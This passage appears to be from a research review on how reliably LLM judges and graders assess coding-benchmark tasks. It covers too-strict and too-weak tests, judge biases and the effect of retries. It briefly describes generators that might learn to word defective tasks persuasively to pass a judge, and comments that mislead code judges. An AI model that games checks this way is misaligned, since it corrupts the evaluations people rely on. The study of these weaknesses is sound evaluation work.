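The reference answer and the grading rule come from the same program, so they agree even if the program implements the task incorrectly. If it sorted the apartments by their highest price instead of their lowest, the run would still succeed, but the grader would reject correct answers. Rerunning the program would reveal a change in the data but repeat this mistake.

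### Submissions that nobody tried

Running a grader gives direct evidence only about the submissions that somebody tried. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, examined patches that three coding tools had written and SWE-bench Verified had accepted. The benchmark ran only the test files that developers had changed along with the original fix. When the researchers ran all the developers' tests, 7.8% of the accepted patches failed.

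They then had a model write new tests that would pass with the reference patch and fail with the tool's patch, or the reverse. These tests revealed different behaviour in 29.6% of the accepted patches. In one case, a geometry program wrongly reported imaginary coordinates when a certain setting was off. The accepted patch skipped the check under that setting, so the program also stopped reporting coordinates that really were imaginary.

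The researchers manually inspected 77 of the patches that the new tests had shown to behave differently from the reference, and found 28.6% of them certainly wrong. For the rest, the difference did not prove an error, because a correct solution may differ from the reference where the task leaves a choice.

Overly strict graders are a bigger problem for this view. A grader that accepts only an exact copy of the reference solution passes all four checks: it accepts the reference, rejects an empty submission, rejects every wrong alteration, and gives the same result on repeated runs. To expose the fault, a developer needs a solution that differs from the reference and that someone has verified is correct.

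*Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026) describes a set of hidden tests that the reference solutions passed, even though two of the tests enforced requirements that were not in the task texts. One required a function to leave its input unchanged, and the other required a particular kind of error for certain invalid inputs. The developers had tried to trace every test to a sentence in the task text, but they noticed these two only after using them in the main runs.

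Running a grader on correct alternative solutions helps if they are varied enough. The final test by Maheshwari and colleagues includes correct attempts with some clicks in a different order or with shorter text, and only one of the 46 graders written without help rejected such an attempt. The number may be low partly because these attempts are close to the reference. *GameEngineBench* examined failures in preliminary runs and corrected tests that had rejected valid solutions, a problem that the reference solutions alone could not have revealed.

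The reference solution can also be wrong. *TestSuiteBench* (2026) derives its specifications, tests and altered programs from existing software, and acknowledges that all of them inherit the software's bugs. If a solution corrected such a bug, the grader could count the correction as a mistake. Every check would still pass, because the reference solution defines the expected verdicts.

In the first version of the sales task, a solution fails if it ranks the "best-selling" products by units. Running the grader reveals this failure, but judging whether the solution deserved to pass requires reading the text.

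*UserSWE* (2026), a benchmark of coding tasks in conversation with a simulated user, combines evidence from running the tests with evidence from reading them. Tests of existing behaviour must pass both before and after the reference fix, and tests of the new behaviour must fail before it and pass after it. *UserSWE* treats these four results as proof that a task can be graded, but not that the agent can get enough information to solve it. A model therefore compared the information available to the agent with the tested behaviour in all 72 tasks, and a person read its findings and decided which tasks to revise or keep.

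## How much harder tests are to judge than task descriptions

Developers would have less need for structured specifications and could run fewer graders if a judge could assess tests as reliably as task texts. But if the judge is much worse at tests, its approval of a text is little evidence that the grade will be correct. Several studies allow a comparison because their judges rated both the text and the tests for the same kind of task. The text came from a real bug report, and the tests came from the change that fixed the bug.

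Most of these studies take their correct answers from the human annotations behind SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *SWE-bench Annotation Instructions* asked annotators whether all reasonable solutions would pass the tests, and warned about tests that rely on a function name or error message found in the reference solution but not in the issue text. On a scale from 0 to 3, a 2 meant that some perfectly reasonable solutions might fail. A 3 could also mean that the tests were too broad, but the instructions did not ask annotators to look for wrong solutions that would pass.

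A bad mark for tests in these annotations therefore usually means the tests are too strict. To predict it, a judge mainly has to notice when the tests require something the text doesn't state, which is easier than working out everything a grader would accept.

### Two raters from 2025

To label 21,336 coding tasks automatically, Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-rebench*, trained the model Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct on the human annotations. The model took the issue text, the reference solution and the tests as input, and judged the issue text and the tests separately. The table shows its results on 413 tasks held out from training.

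| | Issue text | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| Defective, according to people | 84 (20%) | 180 (44%) |
| Accuracy of approving everything | 80% | 56% |
| Accuracy before training | 80% | 60% |
| Accuracy after training | 79% | 67% |
| Recall before training | 26% | 12% |
| Recall after training | 20% | 42% |

The trained model's accuracy was 12 percentage points higher on texts than on tests. But a judge that approved every text would have scored 80%, slightly more than the trained model, whereas on tests the model beat a judge that approved everything by 11 points. The model was weak at both tasks, and training helped only with the tests. Cohen's kappa, calculated from the published precision and recall, fell from about 0.25 to about 0.18 for texts and rose from about 0.10 to about 0.28 for tests.

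Oliva, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2025) built SPICE, a labelling system, after trying to label tasks by hand. Seven researchers spent about 882 hours on 840 tasks, and their agreement never reached the usual minimum for reliable labels. SPICE prompts a model three times for each verdict and takes the majority. For task descriptions, the prompt draws on the reasons that human annotators gave. For tests, the model also receives the reference solution and a map of the code repository. Oliva and colleagues compared the verdicts with the annotators' majority vote on 110 tasks.

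| Model | Accuracy on texts | Accuracy on tests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 87.3% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 82.7% | 65.5% |
| GPT-4o | 81.2% | 68.2% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 79.6% | 68.5% |
| DeepSeek 32B | 76.8% | 43.2% |

The best model at judging task descriptions was the worst at judging tests, so a developer can't choose a judge for both by its results on one. If about 80% of the 110 descriptions were clear, as in the SWE-rebench validation set, most of these models did little or no better on them than a judge that approved everything.

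In a separate check that did not depend on the old annotations, reviewers from the SPICE team read SPICE's verdicts and reasons for 48 tasks. They agreed with 93.5% of the verdicts on task descriptions but only 60% of those on tests. They found that SPICE tended to reject simple but valid tests. When they disagreed with a verdict on tests, SPICE's three runs had usually given inconsistent reasons, so repeating the judgment at least helps identify verdicts that need human review.

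Oliva and colleagues suggest that tests are harder to judge because the judge has to reason about much more material. A verdict on tests took about 83 seconds, compared with 10 for a text. But the human annotators agreed more about tests than about texts. Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.41 for tests and 0.21 for texts. Both values are low, as often happens when one verdict dominates, as "clear" does here, but they are no evidence that people found the tests harder.

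### How SWE-TQ gets its labels

The most detailed comparison is in *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?*, which introduces a set of labelled tasks called SWE-TQ. Its Python part comes from the 1,699 SWE-bench tasks that three people had each annotated. Its multilingual part comes from 2,456 candidate tasks for Multi-SWE-bench, which cover seven other programming languages and had two annotators per task.

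The researchers converted the scores to yes/no labels and kept a task only if all its annotators agreed. They set some tasks aside for evaluation and made the rest available as past examples. For judgments of tests, they set aside the most recent 20% of tasks. For judgments of texts, they set aside a random 30%, because the most recent 20% would have contained only 10 unclear Python texts.

| | Unclear texts | Clear texts | Inadequate tests | Adequate tests |
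|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 18 | 282 | 56 | 109 |
| Multilingual | 26 | 547 | 62 | 286 |

The researchers also looked for annotations that broke the annotators' own rules. Some people had called a task description clear although the necessary information was behind a link that the tested model could not open. Others had approved tests that required an exact error message that the description didn't give. Cleaning removed 3% of the Python labels for descriptions and 15% of those for tests. In the multilingual part, it removed 7% and 18%. All the annotators of these tasks had agreed, so many people seem to have missed the same kind of fault in tests that models do.

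This selection makes SWE-TQ easier than an ordinary collection, because the tasks that divided the annotators were removed. The cleaning may also favour judges that strictly apply the rule about unstated details. Such a judge would have objected to many of the removed tests, and those objections would have counted as false positives under the original labels.

### How many defects the plain prompts caught

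The judges were Qwen3.8-27B, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, three fairly cheap models from 2026. In the simplest method, they read the task and gave a verdict. The main results are F1 scores and false positive rates, from which readers can work out how many defects the judges caught.

Let D be the number of defective items, C the number that the judge catches and W the number of sound items that it wrongly flags. Then

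F1 = 2C ÷ (C + W + D), and therefore C = F1 × (W + D) ÷ (2 − F1).

On Python texts, GPT-5.6 Luna had an F1 of 0.455 and a false positive rate of 5.7%. It therefore wrongly flagged about 16 of the 282 clear texts (0.057 × 282) and caught about 10 of the 18 unclear ones (0.455 × (16 + 18) ÷ (2 − 0.455)), which matches the published recall of 55.6%. The same method gives the other figures.

| | Unclear texts caught | Clear texts flagged | Inadequate tests caught | Adequate tests flagged |
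|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Python** | of 18 | of 282 | of 56 | of 109 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 6 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9 | 46 | 4 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 10 | 16 | 4 | 3 |
| **Multilingual** | of 26 | of 547 | of 62 | of 286 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 8 | 26 | 10 | 10 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 14 | 147 | 17 | 22 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 13 | 111 | 8 | 9 |

On Python, the judges caught between a third and just over half of the unclear texts, but at most 7% of the inadequate tests. The samples are small, but the difference is too large to be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval is about 34% to 75% for the highest rate on unclear texts (10 of 18) and about 3% to 17% for the highest rate on inadequate tests (4 of 56).

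In the multilingual results, all three judges again caught a larger share of the unclear texts than of the inadequate tests, but two of them had a higher F1 on tests. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had an F1 of 15% on texts and 34% on tests. F1 was lower on texts because only 4.5% of them are unclear, while 17.8% of the tests are inadequate, and rarer defects lower precision and therefore F1.

Recall minus the false positive rate gives a fairer comparison, because it doesn't depend on how common defects are. It is zero for a judge that flags items at random. For Python, it was 33 to 50 percentage points on texts and 4 to 7 on tests, and for the multilingual tasks, 26 to 30 points on texts and 10 to 20 on tests. With a plain prompt, tests were harder to judge than texts on both parts of SWE-TQ, but the gap was much larger in Python.

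On Python, no judge flagged more than 7 of the 165 sets of tests. These numbers don't show whether the judges didn't notice the faults or noticed them and didn't think they mattered.

### Judges that learn from past annotations

*Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* proposes a method called EXLABEL, in which a model turns past annotations into written advice. It works through the past tasks one at a time:

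1. The model summarises the task in prose: what type of problem it is, what causes it, and what the tests check.
2. It uses this summary to search its collection of advice and picks the three most relevant entries.
3. It gives a verdict with reasons, then sees the human annotation and the annotators' notes.
4. It writes a new entry with a general understanding of the problem, principles that worked, and any mistake it made. It can also correct or delete older entries.

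For a new task, the model writes a summary, searches the advice and gives a verdict, but adds no new advice. A typical piece of advice is that a test of an error message should allow different wordings unless the exact wording is essential.

SWE-TQ also includes results for SPICE, for a prompt with the three most similar past tasks and their labels, and for the coding agents Codex and Claude Code, which could explore the repository. The table shows how many of the 56 inadequate Python tests each method caught and, after the slash, how many of the 109 adequate ones it wrongly flagged.

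| Method | Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 3 / 1 | 4 / 0 | 4 / 3 |
| Three similar past tasks | 29 / 2 | 11 / 2 | 7 / 4 |
| SPICE | 46 / 27 | 15 / 9 | 50 / 26 |
| Codex | 3 / 1 | 6 / 9 | 17 / 5 |
| Claude Code | 0 / 0 | 3 / 6 | 11 / 5 |
| EXLABEL | 39 / 7 | 42 / 17 | 52 / 23 |

EXLABEL's F1 on these tests was 73% to 79%, compared with 10% to 13% for the plain prompt. On Python texts, the three models with EXLABEL flagged 11, 7 and 11 of the 18 unclear ones and at most 2.5% of the clear ones. With EXLABEL's advice, the judges flagged a larger share of the inadequate tests than of the unclear texts, but they also raised more false alarms on tests.

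The same advice helped much less in other languages. EXLABEL caught 19, 19 and 37 of the 62 inadequate multilingual tests and wrongly flagged 22, 28 and 86 of the 286 adequate ones. Its F1 was 35% to 40%, while a judge that flagged every set of tests would get 2 × 62 ÷ (62 + 348) = 30%.

The researchers then used EXLABEL and GPT-5.6 Luna to filter 5,000 SWE-rebench tasks, which left 1,724. A small model they trained on successful solutions to these tasks solved 66.2% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 54.4% without filtering and 57.8% with the best competing filter. The filter dropped a task if either its text or its tests seemed defective, so the result doesn't show which judgment helped. EXLABEL had also learned from annotations of the collection that SWE-bench Verified comes from, so it may have favoured training tasks that resemble the benchmark.

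### Inability to read code, or a missing rule?

The jump on Python suggests that the plain judges could read the tests but lacked the criteria to find fault with them. In the earlier Django task, the tests accept only one wording of a warning, and the task text never gives that wording. The judge with the plain prompt credited the tests for matching the reference solution's wording, although this match makes them unfair to other solutions. Someone checking whether the parts of a task agree could easily make the same mistake.

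Codex and Claude Code had access to more code but still made the mistake. They searched the repository, found other tests that require exact warnings, and concluded that this was normal practice for the project. They were right about the practice, but a solver would still have no way to guess the wording. EXLABEL reached the right verdict because it advised the model to avoid details that could exclude reasonable alternatives.

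Learning this rule took little data. With GPT-5.6 Luna and a fifth of the past annotations (about 400 tasks), EXLABEL already had an F1 of around 80% on Python tests. SPICE caught most of the inadequate Python tests with two of the three models without learning from past tasks. Its prompt requires the model to support any criticism of the tests with a counterexample, such as a valid solution that the tests would reject.

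EXLABEL also summarises the tests in prose, which could help a model that interprets code poorly. No experiment in the study removes the summaries and keeps the advice, so the effects of the two can't be separated. Results from the other methods suggest that the summaries are not essential. Qwen3.8-27B caught 29 inadequate Python tests when its prompt contained three labelled examples with the original code, and 46 with SPICE.

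A missing rule doesn't explain the multilingual results so well, since EXLABEL drew on past annotations from both parts of SWE-TQ. One possible reason is that different people labelled the multilingual tasks, perhaps with other habits. Another is that solution length is a clue in the Python tasks, where reference solutions average 78 changed lines when the tests are inadequate and 14 when they are adequate. A judge may have done well on Python partly by rating tests inadequate when the change was large. In the multilingual part, the averages are 109 and 134, so length doesn't help in the same way. The models may also be worse at reading tests in some of the other languages.

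### Stronger judges with one narrow question

*Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) provides the best evidence that models can recognise too-strict tests by reading them. The judges, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, saw only the tests and the information given to the tested model. The prompt had them imagine competent developers who had seen neither the tests nor the original fix, and decide whether every correct fix these developers might write would pass. The judges listed each requirement in the tests, marked it as stated, conventional or open, and, for each open one, described a reasonable fix that would violate it.

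One task, for example, is to stop a date-selection form in Django from crashing when a request contains an enormous year. The tests pass only if the program returns exactly "0-0-0". A fix that returns the submitted values, as the form already does for other invalid dates, prevents the crash but fails the tests.

Aggarwal and Hu flagged a task only if both judges objected. On tasks they had not used to develop the prompt, they flagged 100 of the 112 whose tests were known to be too strict (89%) and 4 of the 94 whose tests were known to be fine (4%).

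The judge achieved most of this success without the detailed instructions. On the 138 tasks used for development, a one-paragraph prompt caught 72% of the too-strict tests, compared with 81% for the full prompt. The short prompt still explained that too-strict tests would reject a correct fix that differs from the original. Adding the reference solution to the full prompt made no measurable difference, so a judge looking for this fault may not need every file.

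To test whether the flags were right, Claude Opus 5.5 was used to loosen the disputed requirements in 108 flagged tasks from SWE-bench Verified. When 2,186 patches that had failed were regraded, 61% passed. Loosening a test can also let wrong solutions through, so for comparison the model was forced to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, and 29% of the failed patches passed. When the model was free to decline, it left all of these unflagged tests unchanged, but it was also one of the two judges, so its refusal partly repeats its earlier verdict.

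These results come from clear cases. All three annotators had objected to the tests in 67 of the 112 defective tasks, and the judges caught 65 of those. The other 45 were SWE-Bench Pro tasks that other researchers had later repaired, and the judges caught only 35. Those tasks have longer descriptions, so what they leave open is less obvious. At least 90% of leading systems had solved each of the sound tasks. Aggarwal and Hu did not have their judges rate the clarity of task descriptions, so their study cannot show whether strong models still find tests harder to judge than descriptions. It does show that tests can be easy to judge when the prompt names the fault.

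The wording of the question also matters in other ways. *PAIChecker* (2026) describes a tool that looks for code changes that don't match the issue they are supposed to fix, for instance because they also do something else. Of 644 tasks checked by both tools, SPICE flagged 143, PAIChecker flagged 281, and both flagged 78. If the flags were unrelated, about 62 tasks would be flagged by both (143 × 281 ÷ 644). Although both tools check task quality, a task that passes one is only slightly more likely to pass the other.

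### OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro

This evidence includes almost nothing on tests that are too weak, because the labels rarely cover them. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026) has one of the few comparisons between models and people that include such tests.

An automated filter analyzed the instructions, tests and records of models' attempts for the 731 public SWE-Bench Pro tasks and flagged 286. In one review of the flagged tasks, agents based on Codex ran tests and inspected the repository, and a researcher made the final decision. In a separate review, five experienced software engineers examined each flagged task and formed their own opinion before seeing the filter's analysis.

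| | Agents and a researcher | Engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks judged broken | 200 | 249 |
| Share of the 286 flagged tasks | 70% | 87% |
| Share of the whole benchmark | 27.4% | 34.1% |
| Benchmark tasks with low-coverage tests | 4.1% | 9.4% |

Low-coverage tests check so little of the requested feature that an incomplete solution can pass. The engineers reported them in about 69 tasks, while the agent review had about 30, which suggests that these weak tests are harder for agents to notice than strict ones. But the engineers were also more willing to give a task several labels, so the agents may sometimes have seen the weakness and recorded only the main fault. Comparing the two reviews also doesn't fully separate models from people, because a researcher settled every verdict in the agent review.

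People reviewed only flagged tasks, so the audit shows that the filter's flags were usually right, but not how many broken tasks it missed among the other 445. Those 445 could easily include tasks with weak tests, which leave no failed attempts to investigate.

Work by Dan and colleagues suggests that OpenAI's filter could have missed many broken tasks. They reviewed the whole benchmark and repaired or removed 480 tasks, at least 194 of which the filter had passed. If a quarter of those 194 were broken by the engineers' standard, and no other tasks it passed were, the filter caught about 84% of the broken tasks. If all 194 were broken, it caught at most 56%. The lower figure is unlikely, because some of the repairs were probably precautions.

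### What would settle the question

A better study would have strong judges rate both the descriptions and the tests of the same tasks, with a prompt that names the fault to look for in each. It would report separate results for unclear descriptions, tests that are too strict and tests that are too weak. A combined result for the tests could hide which of the two faults judges miss.

Tests should be labeled by running them on solutions that people have checked against the task text. Zhang and colleagues used execution this way to find graders in existing benchmarks that were too weak. They examined the graders of 146 tasks in τ²-bench, and 33 rejected an attempt that did nothing but accepted one that was only nearly right. In another 24, the database comparison accepted even the attempt that did nothing. Across six benchmarks, they found some graders that were too strict, but more that were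 too lenient. The annotations behind SWE-TQ would have missed many such faults.

Reviewers would also have to examine a random sample of the tasks that the judges approved, so that the study could measure recall. The study could separate the two explanations for the gap by giving some judges the tests as code and others a prose summary, and testing each format with and without the rule about unstated details. If the rule alone closed the gap, developers could just write better prompts. If the summary was also necessary, that would support writing grading rules as explicit specifications.

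The number of defects matters more than the number of tasks. A study needs about 120 defective texts and 120 defective sets of tests to detect a difference between 70% and 85% recall with 80% power at the 5% significance level. SWE-TQ has 18 unclear Python texts among 300, so finding 120 at that rate would require labelling about 2,000 tasks. Planting defects in sound tasks would take less work, but planted defects may be easier to spot than those that task authors overlook.

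## Judge biases, and what selection by a judge does to a set of tasks

If a judge's errors were random, a developer could tolerate many of them, because the accepted tasks would be of the same kinds as the drafts, with fewer defects. Biased errors change the mix of accepted tasks. Suppose 1,000 drafts include 100 that name the wrong file and 100 that leave out a necessary detail. The judge passes 5 of the first group and 55 of the second, or 30% of the defective drafts overall. Missing details make up half of the defects before selection but 92% afterwards (55 of 60), and a second judge with the same weakness would remove few of them.

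Most measurements of judge bias come from chatbot answers or short programs, so applying them to tasks often requires an inference.

| Bias | What researchers measured it on | Likely effect when the judge selects tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Leniency | Answers and programs; also task texts and specifications | Defective tasks pass |
| Preference for its own or related writing | Answers | Tasks from the judge's own model family pass more easily |
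| Preference for predictable text | Answers | Fluent texts with missing details pass |
| Preference for length | Answers | Long texts and large test suites seem thorough |
| Order | Answers, programs and unit tests, in pairs | The position of a draft affects which one the developer keeps |
| Names, comments and other cues | Programs and unit tests | A grader seems to make a check that it doesn't make |
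| Inconsistent scales | Answers | The same cut-off keeps different tasks with different judges |

### Leniency

A judge has to find a fault in an item to reject it, so it will usually accept a flawed item if it misses the flaw. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, had 14 models judge feedback on 366 faulty programs written by high-school students. The judges typically accepted more than 96% of the valid comments but rejected fewer than 25% of the invalid ones. These misses lowered overall accuracy only slightly, because only about 7.5% of the comments were invalid. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most invalid comments (53.5%) but accepted the fewest valid ones (83.8%).

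A judge that passed tasks at the typical rates, 96% of sound drafts and 75% of defective ones, would be a poor filter. If 20% of the drafts were defective, 16% of the accepted tasks would be defective too.

Newer results show that not all judges are lenient. In the replication described earlier, Farrag found that current models accepted about 1% of faulty short programs. Farrag also cites a 2026 study of hardware designs in which eleven of twelve models missed at most 3.5% of the faulty designs, though they rejected between 2% and 59% of the sound ones. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of automatic checkers for model training, concludes that model-based checkers lean towards accepting. But one of its examples, a mathematics model, accepted 2% of the wrong answers and rejected 39% of the correct ones.

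The difference may depend on how visible the fault is. A reviewer can check a short program against a written requirement, but not against one that is missing. The direct evidence on underspecified task texts does point to leniency, since the best prompt that Badertdinov and colleagues tried caught only 40% of them.

### Preference for familiar writing

Judges tend to favour their own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models ranked answers to medical questions, and each placed its own answer higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 places on average. This preference can be partly justified. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) found that stronger models often preferred their own answers because those answers were better. Harmful self-preference persisted mainly on questions the judge answered badly. This is a concern for pipelines in which the generating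 model also checks its own tasks.

Objective criteria do not remove the bias. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, turned the hidden tests of programming problems into yes/no questions for a judge. They then looked only at tests that a program had failed and calculated this ratio:

share of the judge's own failures that it marks as passes ÷ share of unrelated models' failures that it marks as passes.

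A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. Most of the twelve judges had a ratio clearly above 1, and GPT-5's was 20. GPT-5 was right in 97% of its verdicts overall, so it made few errors, but they were heavily concentrated on its own programs.

The bias extends to other models in the judge's own family. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, had judges from four model families compare answers from every pair of families, without letting any model judge its own answers. Because some families wrote better answers, simply comparing how much each judge favoured its own family was misleading, so they compared how much support each family's answers received from different judges. Each family received between 3.4 and 8.4 percentage points more support from its own judge than from the other three.

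The same design would work for tasks, with several model families writing them and each family judging them all. Existing studies of generated tests measure something slightly different. *Silencer* (2025) examines the advantage a model has on a benchmark it wrote and traces that advantage to several causes. *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (2025) warns that the biases may compound when the same model writes the test and grades the answers.

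### Predictable texts with missing details

Judges may prefer answers from models in their own family partly because they favour text they find predictable. In the study by Awuni and colleagues, judges assigned about twice as much probability per token (a word or part of a word) to a related model's answers as to other answers. Controlling for this difference reduced the measured family preference by 61%, although that does not prove that predictability caused the preference.

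The usual measure of predictability is perplexity. If a model assigns the probabilities p₁ to pₙ to the n tokens of a text, each given the tokens before it, then

perplexity = exp(−(log p₁ + … + log pₙ) ÷ n).

Low perplexity means that a text is predictable to a language model. *Evaluating the Evaluator* (Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues, 2025) compared human ratings from eight datasets with perplexity and with the scores of prompted judges. On criteria about writing quality, the human ratings had a correlation of 0.51 with predictability and 0.44 with the judges' scores. On a set of news summaries that people had rated for coherence among other qualities, the correlations were 0.41 for predictability and 0.35 to 0.38 for the judges, depending on the prompt. Quality ratings, including those for coherence, therefore often track how predictable a text is to a model.

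These correlations are with human ratings, so they do not show that judges rely on predictability. The study by Awuni and colleagues provides some evidence that they do. Its judges favored answers that were more predictable to them, even after the study controlled for quality and length.

Predictability correlated only weakly (at most 0.11) with people's ratings of whether replies in a conversation used given facts. For logical correctness, GPT-4's scores had a correlation of 0.68 with human ratings, compared with about 0.34 for two smaller models. Most of the judges rated illogical solutions "very good".

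A fluent task text with a missing detail could pass for the same reason. Perplexity depends only on the words that are present. "Write the names of the three best-selling products" is an ordinary sentence, and adding that sales means revenue after refunds, in pence, would probably make it less predictable. Even a wrong word has little effect on the average. A text of 100 tokens with an average log probability of −1 has a perplexity of 2.7. Replacing one token with a surprising file name whose log probability is −8 raises the perplexity only to 2.9.

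This explanation is still an inference from how judges rate answers to how they rate tasks. A researcher could test it by using the human annotations of SWE-bench to check whether judges miss underspecified task texts more often when the texts are predictable.

### Length and order

*PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of judges, found that when human raters considered two answers equally good but the judge preferred one, it chose the longer answer 68.7% of the time. Two small models favoured long answers slightly less than people did. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) tested judges with meaningless padding and measured a bias of 55% for the smallest judge and about 13% for the strongest. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) lists a related preference for concrete details, such as numbers and technical terms.

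A judge's preference for longer tasks is sometimes justified, because a longer task often specifies more. But a page of background and formatting rules can still leave unclear whether "best-selling" refers to units or revenue.

Order has a larger effect on some judges. When Awuni and colleagues swapped the two answers, the judges changed their choice in 55.4% of cases. Random indecision could not explain this, because a judge that chose a given answer with probability p regardless of its position would reverse its choice with probability 2p(1 − p), which is never more than 50%. The stronger judges in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* reversed 12% to 15% of their choices. Repeating the same prompt does not reveal order bias. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) describes judges that gave almost identical verdicts on every run and still had a severe order bias.

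A judge that rates one task at a time sees no competing drafts, so it cannot favor one because of its position. The order of presentation matters when a judge chooses between drafts or compares a new task with older ones, as the novelty filter of Lu and colleagues does. The order of the files in an audit prompt could also matter, but these studies did not vary it.

### Names and comments in code

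Comments and variable names change how judges rate a program, even though they don't affect what it does. In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025) added misleading features to contest solutions in five programming languages. The table gives GPT-4o's results on Python programs.

| Change to the program | Correct programs accepted | Faulty programs rejected |
|---|---|---|
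| None | 85% | 63% |
| The comment "correct code" | 92% | 51% |
| Random letters as variable names | 87% | 55% |
| Comments that describe a different task | 61% | 83% |

These effects remained even when the judge wrote test cases before giving its verdict. The judges were models from 2024 and early 2025, but *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension* (2026) found that renaming parts of a program can still change a model's conclusions about it.

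*Bias in the Loop* (Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard, 2026) is more relevant to graders, because in one of its experiments judges chose the better of two unit tests. The researchers changed the judge's prompt but not the tests. Adding distracting text to the prompt lowered a GPT-based judge's accuracy from 77.5% to 62.5%.

The sales script ignores order, so a comment such as "compare names, order and revenue" above its final comparison would be false. A judge could easily take the comment as an accurate description of the code. Models often write such comments along with the code, so the comment may describe what the grader was meant to do rather than what it does. Showing the judge the same grader with and without comments would test whether they affect the verdict.

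### Inconsistent scales

A score of 4 out of 5 can mean different things from different judges. In *Learning to Judge*, Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi (2026) had five models write their own criteria and apply them. Each model was fairly consistent with itself, but the models agreed much less with one another. When the models used criteria written by people, their scores correlated with human scores at 0.8 to 0.9 on conversations but below 0.3 on biomedical summaries. A single cut-off for tasks in many subjects may therefore be strict in one subject and lenient or almost arbitrary in another.

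A judge can also contradict itself. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) compared the scores that Llama-3.1-70B gave to individual answers with its choices between two answers. The scores and choices conflicted in 23.3% of pairs. In 15.2% of small groups of answers, the choices were circular or otherwise contradictory, for example when A tied with B and B tied with C, but A beat C.

Wang and colleagues attribute many of the conflicts to coarse scales. Suppose a judge gives one task a 60% probability of a 4 and 40% of a 5, and another task a 60% probability of a 4 and 40% of a 3. Both receive a 4, although their expected scores are 4.4 and 3.6. *TrustJudge* asks for scores on a finer scale and takes the expected value. For pairs, it adds the probabilities of each outcome across both orders and chooses the outcome with the highest total. These changes reduced the conflicts to 14.9%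 and the contradictory groups to 4.4%.

The 23.3% includes pairs with equal scores where the judge preferred one answer, which is a mild conflict. All the figures are for answers, but if tasks behave similarly, a developer who keeps the highest-scoring half of the drafts will get a different set from one who keeps the winners of comparisons. A finer scale would make the selection more consistent, but a judge that never detects a missing detail will consistently give a high score to the task that lacks it.

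### What retries do

Many pipelines send rejected drafts back to the generator, which gives defective tasks more chances to pass. In the earlier example, 200 of 1,000 drafts are defective. The judge passes 30% of those and 95% of the sound ones, so 7.3% of the drafts it passes are defective.

The judge has rejected 140 defective drafts and 40 sound ones. If the generator rewords these drafts without removing the defects, and the judge's new verdicts are independent of the old ones, the second round adds 42 defective tasks and 38 sound ones. Almost all the tasks added in later rounds are defective.

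| Verdicts allowed per draft | Sound tasks accepted | Defective tasks accepted | Defective share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 760 | 60 | 7.3% |
| 2 | 798 | 102 | 11.3% |
| 3 | 800 | 131 | 14.1% |
| 4 | 800 | 152 | 16.0% |
| 5 | 800 | 166 | 17.2% |
| 6 | 800 | 176 | 18.1% |

With up to five attempts, including the original draft, about 17% of the accepted tasks are defective. A fifth rewording raises the share to 18%. With more rewordings, the share would approach 20%, the same as without the judge.

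If the judge always gave a reworded draft its old verdict, retries would change nothing. If some defects are easier to see than others, the result lies between that case and the table. With the wrong file names and missing details from the start of this section, the defective share is 13% after five verdicts, because the judge keeps catching most of the wrong file names. A generator that sees the judge's objections could also push the defective share above the table's figures by learning to word defective tasks more persuasively.

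Real repairs lower the defective share, but they have to work most of the time. If each rewrite removes the defect with probability r, the defective share after many rounds is 0.2 × 0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.7r), so r must be about 0.74 to get back to 7.3%.

Replacing a rejected draft with a new one is safer. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) derives the rule for independent attempts. If each attempt has probability a of producing a sound draft that is accepted, and probability b of producing a defective draft that is accepted, the defective share of accepted drafts is b ÷ (a + b), however many attempts it takes. Here a is 0.76 and b is 0.06, so the share is 0.06 ÷ 0.82, or 7.3%.

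However, this rule assumes that every new draft is equally likely to be defective, which is false if some topics are harder to write tasks for. Suppose 5% of drafts are defective in four fifths of the topics and 80% in the remaining fifth, so the average is still 20%. If a developer keeps generating drafts until every topic has one accepted task, 12.5% of the accepted tasks will be defective, including more than half of those in the difficult topics.

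Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, measured this effect on answers to mathematics problems. When a problem needed two attempts before an automatic checker accepted an answer, human experts judged 28% of the accepted answers wrong. That rose to 35% for problems that needed three or four attempts and 49% for those that needed five to eight. Two model judges marked only 24% and 13% of the answers in this last group wrong, so auditing with another model could greatly understate the error rate. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) had earlier found a similar rise for generated code.

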